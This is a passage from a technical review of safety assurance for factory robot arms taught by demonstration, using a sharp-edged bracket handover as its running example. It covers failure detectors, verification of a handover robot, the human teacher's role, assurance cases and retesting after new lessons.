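None of this limits how many failures the detector misses, since a detector that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that one would require calibration on failed runs as well as successful ones. The factory could stage some failed runs with a blunt dummy, but the resulting bound would cover only failures like the staged ones. Raising the threshold to reduce false stops also makes real failures easier to miss.

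### How many failures they catch

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel on a real robot that had to push a chair. They calibrated the detector on ten successful runs, then tested it on ten failed runs and ten other successful ones. Comparing plans caught eight of the failures, and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Because the test included only ten failures, we can be 95% confident only that the detector misses at most 26% of such failures.

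The alarm came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. A bracket handover takes about ten seconds, so an alarm that late at the bench would be useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* points out that a short average detection time can also be misleading, because a detector that raises an alarm immediately on every run has one.

Using two kinds of signal mattered more in simulation. When most failures involved the robot confidently doing the wrong thing, comparing plans caught only 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also increased the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

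Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. The best balanced accuracy for each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Alarms often coincided with a visible mishap, such as a part slipping from the gripper. Computing their new detection score took about 0.04 seconds per step, versus 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's comparison of plans on the same hardware.

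The detector did much worse when the surroundings changed. The team crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds from the usual setting, most scores flagged too many runs, and some flagged nearly all runs, including successes. Thresholds based on successful runs in the changed setting worked better. Agia and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated task with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The robot still closed the box in 41% of runs, but the detectors that scored how unfamiliar the images looked raised an alarm in all of those runs.

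Because a newly taught skill is unfamiliar, a factory would prefer a failure detector that already works on tasks it has never encountered. *SAFE* attempts to provide one. It used 30 successes and 30 failures from each of thirteen real tasks, such as putting a knife on a plate, and held back three tasks at a time for testing. On the familiar tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 87% of the time. On the held-back tasks this fell to 64%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The bound on false alarms also failed on new tasks in three of five benchmarks, because scores on those tasks no longer resembled those in the calibration set. *Foresight* (2026) predicts how the scene should develop and looks for failure in those predictions, but its guarantee also holds only when new scores resemble those in the calibration set.

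More recent detectors are faster and need less information from the policy. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, September 2026) describes a camera-based monitor from Siemens that works with any controller. The monitor first learns from 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings, then from a much smaller set in which people have marked the phases of the task and any failures. In 40 real trials, two arms packed reels, one handing each reel to the other. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, it detected 11 of 12 failures. It never triggered an unnecessary recovery in either setting.

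The monitor takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to process each set of images. This is much faster than 14 seconds, but a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second still covers up to 32 centimetres in that time. The monitor also learned to recognise failures more slowly than it learned the phases of a task. On a deliberately difficult test set, its average precision for failures, where 100% is perfect, was 46% after training on 13 marked runs of each of four tasks, and rose to 72% with 100 runs in total. Five demonstrations without failures would be a poor substitute for these marked runs. Ajith and colleagues observed no false alarms, but they leave conformal calibration to future work and so have no bound on the false-alarm rate.

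### Asking the teacher for more examples

An uncertain robot can ask the worker to take over briefly and then learn from what she does, instead of stopping for good. This is a variant of DAgger in which the robot has to decide when asking is worth her time.

With ConformalDAgger, the method in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), the robot puts an interval around each action it predicts and asks for help when the interval exceeds a set width. If the teacher steps in and her action falls outside the interval, the robot widens its later intervals, and if her action falls inside, it narrows them slightly. The calibration therefore adapts to the teacher's current behaviour, without assuming that she still behaves as she did during the first lesson.

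The researchers tested this with a robot that wiped a whiteboard and a teacher who operated it through virtual reality. While she wiped in a straight line, the robot's uncertainty stayed below the threshold even though her corrections were a little noisy. When she switched to a zigzag, the uncertainty rose above the threshold halfway through the run, and the robot requested up to about 35 time steps of help. An earlier method, LazyDAgger, also requested help but not in every run, so it collected less data on the new pattern. Two others, EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, did not detect that the robot needed more help in this task.

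At the bench, this would be useful if the worker changed her grip or the bracket's shape changed slightly. But the method treats any lasting change in the teacher's behaviour as the new standard. If she becomes careless and begins to turn the sharp end towards her colleague, the robot will detect the difference, request more examples and learn to do the same. And if she never steps in, the robot has nothing to compare its predictions with.

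### A dangerous handover that looks normal

Suppose the robot has learned the window rule and smoothly hands a bracket, sharp end first, to a colleague across the bench.

The successive plans agree because the policy is not uncertain about what to do. Its internal features look like those of a success, and the handover meets the usual definition of success because the bracket reached a person within the time limit. A vision-language model that judges progress would probably also rate it a success. A score for unfamiliar images might rise because someone is standing in a new place, unless the software crops the images to the bracket. But the score might rise just as much for a green glove, and if the factory adds enough harmless changes to the calibration runs to stop such nuisance alarms, it may also stop the alarm for the person's new position. Xu and colleagues noticed that their scores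 sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score could miss the failure in this handover, because the gripper opens and closes exactly when it should.

| What happens at the bench | Likely response of a detector |
|---|---|
| The bracket slips from the gripper | Alarm, often at about the moment it slips |
| The arm wavers between two ways of grasping | Alarm as successive plans disagree |
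| The arm freezes in front of the worker | Alarm after a delay, from the lack of progress |
| The worker wears new gloves, and all is well | Possibly a false alarm |
| The arm smoothly presents the sharp end to a colleague | Probably none |

Calibration can make the last case worse because it relies on a person to decide which past runs were successes. If that person checks only whether the bracket arrived, they will count handovers in which the edge faced a hand as successes, and the detector will treat those handovers as normal.

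A detector that examines how objects relate to each other has a better chance of detecting the failure. The detector in *RAFAIL* (2026) scores each relationship separately for novelty, so it could in principle flag an edge that always pointed away from hands and now points at one. However, it relies on the policy's estimate of which relationships matter, and a policy that has learned the window rule may give the edge and the hand little weight.

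A detector can also check for conditions specified in advance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) describes Code-as-Monitor, in which a language model writes constraints for a task and a vision-language model turns them into programs that check the robot's camera images. If one constraint is "the sharp end never faces a hand", such a program could detect when the window rule causes a violation. But this requires a person or model to identify the hazard first, so the detector loses the advantage of working without a list.

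### Stopping in the middle of a handover

Even a correct alarm helps only if the robot can do something safe next. Before the arm comes within reach of the worker, it can stop or put the bracket back. In one simulated benchmark, the *SAFE* detector flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot could stop with almost no loss.

Later in the handover, the right response depends on what the worker is doing. If she is already reaching for the bracket, drawing it back would be better than stopping the arm, which would leave the sharp edge in the path of her hand. If her fingers have closed around the bracket, drawing it back could pull the edge through them. If the robot holds on, she may tug at the bracket, and if it lets go, the bracket may fall on her foot unless she has a firm grip.

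False alarms therefore carry their own risk. At a 5% rate and sixty handovers an hour, the arm would interrupt three good handovers every hour, some of them with the worker's hand already on the metal. The factory could reduce this risk by having the arm pause just outside her reach and continue only if the detector has raised no alarm by then. Once the arm continues, the robot would need a different response to an alarm at each stage of the handover, so it would have to know which stage it was in. Ajith and colleagues' monitor identified the phase of a task correctly about 93% of the time. If the robot mistakes a hand that has closed on the bracket for one that is still reaching, the arm will pull the blade away through her fingers.

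## The person as teacher and teammate

The arm should hold on, let go or draw back depending on what the worker's hand is doing, so an engineer who verifies only the robot leaves out much of what determines whether the worker gets cut. She gave the five demonstrations while standing within reach of the blade, and how she takes a bracket will change as she gets used to the arm.

### Safety during the lesson

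During hand-guiding, the controller usually compensates for gravity by making the motors carry the arm's weight, so a person can move it with little force. Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*, planned an experiment with such an arm. They point out that the teacher needs no extra equipment and can't record a motion that the robot's joints can't perform. But the compensation works properly only if the controller has the right weight for the part. If the controller is still set for a plastic housing, the arm will tend to sink when it holds a heavier bracket, and the worker's receiving hand may be underneath.

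Two common protections are an enabling switch and a reduced speed. The switch has three positions, and the arm moves only while the teacher holds it in the middle one, so the arm stops if she lets go or clenches her hand in fright. The reduced speed is conventionally at most 250 millimetres per second. Both help against unexpected arm movement, but they help less against a sharp part, because the teacher guides the wrist with one hand and puts the other on the bracket. Even at the reduced speed, the arm can carry several times the energy limit for contact between an edge and a clamped hand.

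Teachers also give unsafe demonstrations. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people received safety guidelines and then taught an arm by hand-guiding, by joystick and by gesture. About 4% of their 168 demonstrations could have damaged the robot or its task board if the arm had repeated them. At that rate, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of the worker's five demonstrations was unsafe. The 4% covers only damage to equipment, so a factory can't use it to estimate how often a demonstration would endanger a person. A joystick would let the worker teach from outside the arm's reach, but someone still has to be within reach to receive the bracket.

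### Guiding a robot that practises

The danger grows if the robot practises by trial and error, because then no one is guiding its arm by hand. Eder and colleagues describe a method for narrowing the robot's choices that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal published in 2006. Thomaz and Breazeal had watched people train a simulated robot by rewarding it. The algorithm treated each reward as feedback on the robot's last action, but people also used rewards to guide its next one.

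They therefore gave people a separate way to guide the robot. A person could direct it to an object, and it chose only among actions involving that object. If a robot can do six things with each of five objects, this reduces its choices from thirty to six. Without guidance, the robot went back to choosing at random. Guided robots learned better and had fewer failed trials, and their behaviour was easier to understand. Suay (2016) later tried interactive reinforcement learning on a real humanoid robot and also found that guidance reduced learning time.

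Eder and colleagues suggest steering exploration towards safe actions in the same way. At the bench, the robot could practise freely, choosing only from movements that keep the cut edge turned away from people.

Guidance differs from a safety rule, though. It was optional in the 2006 method, so if a worker looked away for a moment, the robot would choose its actions at random with a blade in its gripper. A safe version would have to stop the arm instead. The finding about rewards also matters here, because if the worker presses "good" to encourage the arm to come closer, an ordinary learner will credit its last action, which may have been to swing the blade towards her.

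### One handover, verified three ways

Most robot verification treats the person as an obstacle or leaves them out. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) verified a whole handover, including the person's part in it. Their robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and helps someone assemble a table. It picks up a part, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the part and pulls gently. BERT 2 lets go only if its sensors detect, within a time limit, that the person is facing the part, has a hand on it and is pulling.

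The team wrote eight requirements, drawing partly on ISO's robot standards, and checked them with a mathematical model, a simulator and trials with people. They began with the success rate. A factory might need 95% of handovers to succeed, while 60% would be enough for a research prototype.

The mathematical model used PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of an outcome as well as whether it is possible. Four of the model's nine parts represented a person who never lost interest and always looked, gripped and pulled correctly. The team guessed that each sensor would be right 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of almost 100%.

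The simulator ran BERT 2's real control code with a simulated human head and hand, and only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The part sometimes fell from the robot's hand, which the model didn't allow for. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the part 100 times to check which was more accurate. It lost its grip three times, which was less often than the simulator predicted but more often than the model did.

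Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Two failed because the robot lost its grip, three because the motion-tracking system lost track of the part, and seven because the robot didn't detect a gentle pull.

The team used these results to correct the simulator. They gave it more realistic weights, materials and joint limits, and made its tracking system lose the part occasionally. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1. After these changes, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded. In one run the control code crashed because the motion-planning software didn't respond in time, a fault that had not appeared in the trials with people.

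Correcting the model was harder. When the team entered the measured sensor error rates, the calculated success rate stayed at almost 100%. The model let the robot check its sensors again and again for up to 100 seconds, so a pull that it missed once would soon register. But the measured rates were failures per handover, not per reading. Once the model allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. The team then added the lost grips and the software crash:

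$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880.$$

The factors are the chances that the robot detects the pull, locates the hand, keeps its grip and plans its motion.

The three methods now agreed to within 0.2 percentage points, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the team had used the trial results to adjust the other two. If the 100 trials were independent, their results are consistent with a true success rate between about 80% and 94%, which is enough to conclude that BERT 2 misses the factory target and meets the research one. The earlier disagreements were arguably more useful than the final agreement because they led the team to the lost grips and the mistake about sensor readings.

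Webster and colleagues also checked the other seven requirements without trying to make the methods agree. The table gives the number of times the robot met each requirement, out of the runs that tested it.

| Requirement | Trials with people | Simulation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete at least 95% of handovers (60% for research) | 88 of 100 | 439 of 500 | 88.0% |
| Don't hand over if the person isn't ready | Never tested | 53 of 53 | 100% |
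| Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| Reach a decision within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | No figure reported |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Stay below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Never tested | Not modelled |

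For a blade, the second requirement is the most important, and the evidence for it is the weakest. The volunteers had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and they were ready in every trial, so the robot could never let go too early. The simulator counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never show up as a violation. In the model, the person always behaved correctly and the sensors never mistook an unready person for a ready one. A perfect score in two columns is therefore almost no evidence of whether BERT 2 would release a blade to someone who isn't holding it.

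The speed requirement near people has a gap too. The simulated hand never came within ten centimetres of the robot, but real hands did. The robot also sometimes exceeded its restricted speed when it reset itself, so the team recommended a speed limit for resets.

### After the handover is taught anew

If a worker now taught BERT 2 to hand over brackets, some of the evidence would still apply. The requirements about reaching a decision concern the code that opens the hand, and that code stays the same if the lesson changes only the arm's motion. If the new skill is a neural network that also decides when to open the hand, the factory has to check those requirements again.

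The rate of lost grips depends on the part's shape and weight, so someone has to measure it again when the part changes. The rate of missed pulls may change too. People will probably pull more gently on a sharp bracket than on a piece of a table, so the robot will miss more pulls. An engineer could make the pressure sensor more sensitive, but then a light touch might make the robot let go.

Computing time is a minor obstacle. On a laptop, PRISM needed about two minutes at most to build the final model and check a requirement. A simulated handover took 69 seconds on average, so 500 of them would take less than ten hours on one computer. The slow parts are running trials with people and writing the model, which the team did by hand in about 300 lines. A learned policy has no list of steps to copy into such a model, so someone would have to work them out, and the worker who taught the skill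 is unlikely to know how.

The eight requirements also need attention, because none specifies which way the part should face. A robot that always held out the bracket sharp end first could satisfy all of them.

### What teachers think the robot has learned

The worker also needs to judge whether her lesson has worked. Mehak and colleagues describe a learned skill as a black box, meaning that non-experts can't easily tell what the robot has learned or how.

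*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and compares when each robot learned with when its teacher could see signs of learning. In some studies, the robot followed a script or replayed fixed motions and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses gave an impression of learning. In three of these studies, the teachers adapted to the robot by exaggerating their movements or changing their timing, even though nothing they did could affect its later behaviour.

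The same misunderstanding could easily happen at the bench. When the worker pushes the gripper to turn the edge away from her, the arm yields because its controller lets people move it. She may take this to mean it has accepted the correction, but if the software isn't recording, the next bracket will come out the same. If the robot retrains overnight, she sees no change during the lesson and can't choose her next demonstration to address what it got wrong. Dallas and colleagues found that this arrangement limits the variety of demonstrations and makes the robot learn less well.

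Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure such misunderstandings. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes. The teachers wrote down what they meant to teach, and a language model matched this to a list of concepts the robot could learn. In one example, a teacher wants to show different shapes and colours but uses three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colours. People taught significantly better when they received feedback comparing their intention with what the robot had learned than when they received feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

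Their mismatch score is supposed to run from 0 for full agreement to 1 for none. The formula they give is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{concepts both intended and learned}}{\text{concepts learned}}.$$

For the example above, the formula as written gives 0, because the one thing the robot learned was something the teacher intended. But Richter and colleagues score the example as 0.5, which counts the missing concept. Counting missing concepts is essential for safety rules. If the worker means to teach "bring it to me" and "keep the edge away from people", and the robot learns only to bring the bracket, the formula as written would give 0, meaning perfect agreement.

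This kind of feedback also depends on a list of concepts the robot can learn. A planner that works with named relations between objects could supply one. A large neural network has no such list, so the factory would have to watch the robot in varied situations to find out what it has learned.

Inexperienced teachers also misjudge what the robot can do with their demonstrations. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks $(ST)^2$* (2025), 16 people, 14 of them new to teaching by demonstration, taught an arm a long task and marked key points along the way. They could then have the arm repeat the task up to a chosen point and demonstrate the rest again themselves. One participant skipped several key points and later asked the arm to continue by itself to the fifth. The arm strayed so far from the expected path that the participant had to reset it. If the arm had been holding a sharp-edged bracket,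 the same mistake would have moved the sharp edge somewhere the participant didn't expect.

Training can reduce the difference between novices and experts. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) used machine teaching, which works out what examples would most help a particular learning algorithm, to guide novices while they taught a movement with eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning performance by 89% on that movement and by 70% on movements they hadn't practised teaching. An hour or two of such training before the first bracket could be worthwhile. It would make her a more effective teacher, though not necessarily a safer one unless it also covered hazards such as the cut edge.

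### A motion that colleagues can read

A colleague who takes over at the next shift doesn't know what the worker taught the arm. It looks the same as it did when it handed over only housings, and he may reach for the part in the same way. Eder and colleagues emphasise that people interpret any movement by another agent as purposeful, and form expectations that only experience can change. They argue that a robot choosing between tasks has to send signals that people understand without effort.

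Legible motion is one such signal. A motion is legible if an observer can tell early on where it is going. The most efficient path often isn't legible. Suppose the arm starts midway between two workers and will bring a bracket to one of them, at a point 40 centimetres ahead and 15 centimetres to the left or right. A quarter of the way along, the two straight paths are only 7.5 centimetres apart. If the arm moves sideways first and then forwards, both workers can tell sooner whose bracket it is. The detour takes longer, and somebody has to make sure it doesn't pass through anyone's space.

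Demonstrations don't necessarily produce legible motion. The worker knows where she is guiding the arm, so she has no reason to exaggerate its direction for an onlooker. The receiver also needs to be able to tell which way the edge is facing. If the arm turns the blunt end outwards while it is still over the tray, the receiver can check the bracket before reaching for it.

Gaze is another signal. According to Eder and colleagues, people would expect a robot with a head and eyes to look at the shared task, and to look towards a source of danger as a warning. This could help a colleague who hasn't noticed the cut edge, but it could also mislead him. If a script turns the robot's head towards his hand while the policy works from images that don't show the hand, he will think the robot has taken it into account. The scripted robots in the review by Dallas and colleagues misled their teachers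 in much the same way.

A factory could test whether colleagues understand a robot's new skill before they work with the robot. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a test in which people see a robot act in a few sample environments and then predict what it will do in a new one, with some also having to explain their reasoning. At the bench, a colleague could watch the arm hand a blunt dummy to the worker, then say which way the marked edge will face when the colleague himself stands on the opposite side. If he predicts "away from me" and the arm turns the edge towards the window, and therefore towards him, the test has revealed both that he misunderstood what the robot would do and that the robot made a mistake.

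### When trust depends on experience

People usually judge a machine by their own experience with it, which the BERT 2 trials suggest can be misleading. Four of the ten volunteers had ten successful handovers out of ten, while one had only six. Judging by their own trials, they would put the same robot's success rate anywhere from 60% to 100%. The volunteers need not have differed in skill. If the true success rate were 88% for all of them, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the ten would have six successes or fewer.

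Rare dangers are even harder to judge from experience. Suppose the bracket skill brings the edge dangerously close to a hand once in 2,000 handovers. A worker who receives sixty brackets an hour for eight hours has a 79% chance of finishing the shift without such an event, and she might not notice one that left her unhurt. Dropped brackets are much easier to notice, so her trust could come to depend on how smoothly the arm works, whether or not it is safe.

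Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people may give less control input as they come to trust a robot's autonomy. They also argue that people have to perceive a robot as safe, which may require a considerable safety margin. This is sensible, but the extra margin could get people into the habit of reaching in earlier, which would use up some of it. The factory would have to check how closely people work with the arm on the first day and again several months after the lesson.

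### The worker as safeguard and as source of variation

Unlike any supervisor, a person at the bench can recognise a sharp edge that nobody entered in the safety settings, refuse a bracket that the arm presents badly, and teach the handover again. Eder and colleagues count this among the benefits of involving a person, since she can influence the learning so that its result meets the safety requirements. They also cite research in which operators valued transparency and control more than greater autonomy.

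But she can prevent an injury only if she notices the problem in time. If she needs half a second to react, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres before she does anything, which is more than the ten-centimetre distance in the example rule. She is also reaching for the bracket at the time, so the mistake endangers the person who is supposed to correct it. Her corrections are more useful between handovers, when she can improve the next one.

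The person is also a large source of variation. In the trials with BERT 2, seven of the twelve failures happened because people pulled too gently to reach the robot's pressure threshold. These volunteers were trained and trying to make the handover succeed, and most had experience with robots. Tired or distracted workers would presumably vary more. The PRISM model has a setting for the chance that a person loses interest, but Webster and colleagues left it at zero. A factory would have to find a realistic value for its own staff.

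Some purposes may not require a detailed model of each worker. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest looking for simple models that work for nearly everyone, such as those in cars that detect signs of sleepiness in a driver's eyes. Similarly, a robot arm at a bench could pause when the receiver looks away. Eder and colleagues propose tracking people's eyes to follow their attention and predict when their minds wander. BERT 2's cruder gaze check relied on the position and direction of the head, so a worker who faced the bracket while thinking about something else would have passed.

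## Approving new skills after the robot is in service

If the worker reaches for the bracket a little earlier each month, the conditions assumed in the factory's approval of the arm gradually stop holding, even though nobody has changed the arm. Rushby describes this as software ageing, in which a program stays the same while its surroundings change. He expects certified software to fail mainly because an assumption behind it no longer holds. Teaching adds to the problem because every lesson changes the program as well. A factory that keeps teaching its arm has to keep renewing the approval, which requires a record of what the approval depends on.

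### Writing the assumptions down

Developers traditionally obtain certification by following prescribed steps and producing prescribed evidence. The claims that the evidence supports stay largely implicit, so it is hard to tell which ones no longer hold after a new part is added. An assurance case is an explicit argument that a system is acceptably safe, setting out its claims, evidence and assumptions. According to Rushby, the idea began in Britain after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters.

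He proposes writing the case as theorems of the form

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash R,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". If the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold, the system $S$ meets the requirement $R$. Other writers prefer to attach words such as "presumably" to a claim, but a theorem prover can't do anything with "presumably". In Rushby's version each doubt becomes an assumption that somebody can examine.

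For the bracket, let $R$ be the rule that the cut edge never comes within ten centimetres of a hand while the arm is moving. Let $S$ include a supervisor that caps the arm at 250 millimetres per second and orders a stop when the measured distance from edge to hand falls to 16 centimetres. Suppose the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.1 seconds to brake steadily, and the measurement is never wrong by more than 2 centimetres. If the hand stays still, the true distance when the arm stops is at least

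$$16 - 2 - 2.5 - 1.25 = 10.25 \text{ centimetres.}$$

The proof is this short because the assumptions do most of the work:

| Assumption | Can a machine check it in service? | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The bracket has no sharp edge except the marked one | No | Inspect the part |
| The part in the gripper is the one somebody inspected | Partly, from its weight and shape | Keep similar parts off the bench |
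| The measured distance is within 2 cm of the true one | Partly, by comparing several cameras | Work out when all the cameras could be wrong together |
| The arm stops within 0.2 seconds while holding this part | Yes, by timing test stops | Set the schedule for the tests |
| The supervisor is the version the engineer verified | Yes, by comparing digital fingerprints | Decide who may install a new version |
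| Hands stay still until the arm has stopped | Yes, but only after someone has moved | Train the staff and respond to breaches |
| Nobody gets cut as long as $R$ holds | No | Judge whether $R$ is the right requirement |

The proof of $R$ doesn't need the last assumption, but the factory needs it to conclude that the worker is safe. The assumption is false for the current $R$, which still allows a stationary arm to hold the bracket out edge first. Runtime checks would not reveal this, because they would all pass.

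The assumption about hands is weak in a different way. A camera check can easily detect that someone has reached in early and give the factory a record of it, but it can't prevent it. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, so it could reach the edge just as the arm begins to brake.

Such a record is still useful. Rushby points out that a broken assumption doesn't necessarily mean an accident is near, and that the response can range from making a note to starting a recovery. One early reach towards the blunt end might only need to be logged. If the log shows twenty in a shift, the theorem's assumption no longer matches how people work at this bench, and the factory should stop handing over brackets until it has dealt with the mismatch.

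Some assumptions can't be checked directly. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was reacting to essentially random data. The unit that measured the aircraft's motion had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, and the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. Rushby comments that engineers can't always detect a faulty component, and that fault tolerance would be easy if they could.

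Comparing several sensors helps if they don't all fail in the same way. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) suggests having each sensor report a range that should contain the true value. Suppose three cameras put the edge 15 to 17, 16 to 19 and 28 to 30 centimetres from the hand. If at most one camera is wrong, the true distance must be between 16 and 17 centimetres, the only range where two of the reports overlap. But if all three cameras run the same software, and it mistakes the blunt end of the bracket for the sharp one, they will agree on a wrong answer.

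### Finishing the certification after the lesson

In the 2007 paper, Rushby explains that the settings that fit an airliner's shared computers to a particular aircraft can run to 50,000 lines, with far too many possible combinations to test. But each aircraft uses only one combination, so a program could check that one against the requirements just before loading it. This would preserve much of the value of certification. Rushby calls this just-in-time certification, and Eder and colleagues borrowed the idea.

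At the bench, the integrator could prepare the theorem when installing the arm and leave blanks for the part's weight, its size and the position of its sharp edges. After the lesson, software would fill in the blanks and try to complete the proof. If it succeeded, it would issue a certificate that a separate, simpler program could check. If it failed, the arm would not run the skill with a real bracket.

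Rushby thinks runtime checks could even be more credible than design-time checks, because they only need to cover what could follow from the current state, perhaps for just the next few seconds. The Munich shield already works this way, verifying a braking manoeuvre before each short step.

He says that only automated calculations can move to runtime, not human judgements. In the 2008 paper he adds that certification is ultimately a human judgement, and that perhaps nobody should try to mechanise it completely. For the bracket, as the table shows, a machine can time the arm's stops, but a person has to look at the part and consider whether the requirement leaves out some way someone could get hurt.

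However, the assessor's job could become much smaller. If the software did as much of the work as it could, the assessor might need ten minutes (the figure is a guess) to inspect a bracket, confirm the marked edges and think about the requirement. Approving one new skill a day would then be quite manageable. But the assessor might start clicking "confirm" within seconds, without exercising judgement, particularly when the software has already displayed a certificate.

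### Evidence that goes out of date

In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which link the claims in an assurance case to data from the system in service. When the data move outside agreed limits, someone has to change the system, the argument or both. Suppose the assurance case for the bracket includes the claim that people reach in early in fewer than one handover in 500. If the logged rate rises to one in 50, software can mark that claim and every conclusion that depends on it as doubtful, and slow the arm until someone investigates.

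Data that show no failures need careful interpretation because they have more than one possible explanation. Rushby mentions a surprising result about combining evidence: more tests without a failure can sometimes reduce confidence in whatever judges the tests, rather than increase confidence in the system.

Suppose the factory thinks there is a 10% chance that its camera check is broken and would never detect an edge that came too close. It also thinks the skill is equally likely to bring the edge too close in 2% of handovers or never to do so. After 300 handovers without an alarm, the probability that the check is broken rises to about 18%, and the probability that the skill is dangerous falls to about 9%. Thousands more handovers without an alarm would hardly lower the second figure, because a broken check would stay silent even if the skill were dangerous.

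Staging one violation with a blunt dummy resolves most of this uncertainty. If the check registers the violation, the factory can rule out this fault, and the probability that the skill is dangerous drops to about 0.2%. A factory that renews its approval from service data should stage violations regularly, since the check may break at any time.

Engineers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a machine-learned component. It covers safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and engineers record an argument and evidence at each stage. A lesson at the bench compresses most of these stages into a few minutes, and the worker handles the data stage alone. AMLAS requires engineers to consider whether the data are complete. Five demonstrations from the same side of the bench clearly aren't, and they can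 lead to faults like the window rule. An assessor could spot the gap in the data from where the worker stood, without understanding the network.

### How one lesson can spoil another

Teaching the robot a new skill can also invalidate evidence about an old one if both skills share one network's weights. Engineers call this interference, or forgetting when the old skill gets worse.

A short calculation shows why it happens so readily. Let $L(\theta)$ be the network's error on housings when its weights are $\theta$. Training on housings has already brought this error close to a minimum. If the bracket lesson changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the error becomes approximately

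$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $H$ measures how steeply the error rises in each direction. At a minimum the added term can't be negative, so a small change made only for the sake of brackets either leaves the housing skill as it was or makes it worse. How much worse depends on which weights move. Changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the error if the curvature in that direction is 100, but only 0.005 if it is 1.

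Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing old housing recordings into the new training data. This keeps the average error on housings low, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm will behave as before in rare situations the recordings don't include. So the factory has to retest the housing skill and every other skill the network performs.

The cost grows with the square of the number of skills. If the factory retests everything after each of $k$ lessons, it runs

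$$1 + 2 + \cdots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

sets of tests. For 20 skills that is 210 sets. At 300 one-minute trials per set, the testing takes 1,050 hours, compared with 100 hours if each skill needs testing only once.

Separate modules make the smaller figure possible. SymSkill already works this way, and an engineer can do something similar with a large network by freezing it and adding a small set of new weights for each skill. A model that learns from a video without changing its weights has the same advantage if it stores one video per skill and starts each task afresh. Given the same housing video and the same camera images, it will behave as it did before the bracket lesson.

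Keeping the software separate isn't sufficient, though. Rushby examines the same question for aircraft, where the American aviation authority certifies only whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Certifying components separately requires partitioning, which ensures that a faulty program can't overwrite another program or its data, or stop it from running. But even well-partitioned programs can interact through the machine they control. For example, a jet engine must not exceed idle thrust while its thrust reverser doors are unlatched, because the thrust could blow them off. Engineers wouldn't discover this interaction by studying only the two control programs and the messages between them.

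A similar problem can arise at the bench. The bracket skill might respond to a poor grasp by putting the bracket back in the nearest tray. If that is the housing tray, the housing skill may later pick up the bracket and hand it over at full speed, without accounting for its edge. Both modules would be working as they did in testing. The skills also share the program that selects between them, and an error there can send a bracket directly to the housing skill. After each lesson, the factory can therefore reuse its old evidence about the individual skills, but it still has to test how the robot chooses between them and whether anything one skill leaves behind affects the next.

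### What European law requires of a machine that learns

The recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) describe machinery like this arm, which works on defined tasks in structured surroundings but can still learn new actions there. The binding provisions, in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), apply from 20 January 2027, when they replace a 2006 directive. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which can be the firm that sells the machine under its own name or a factory that builds one for its own use. In the bracket example, the integrator is the manufacturer.

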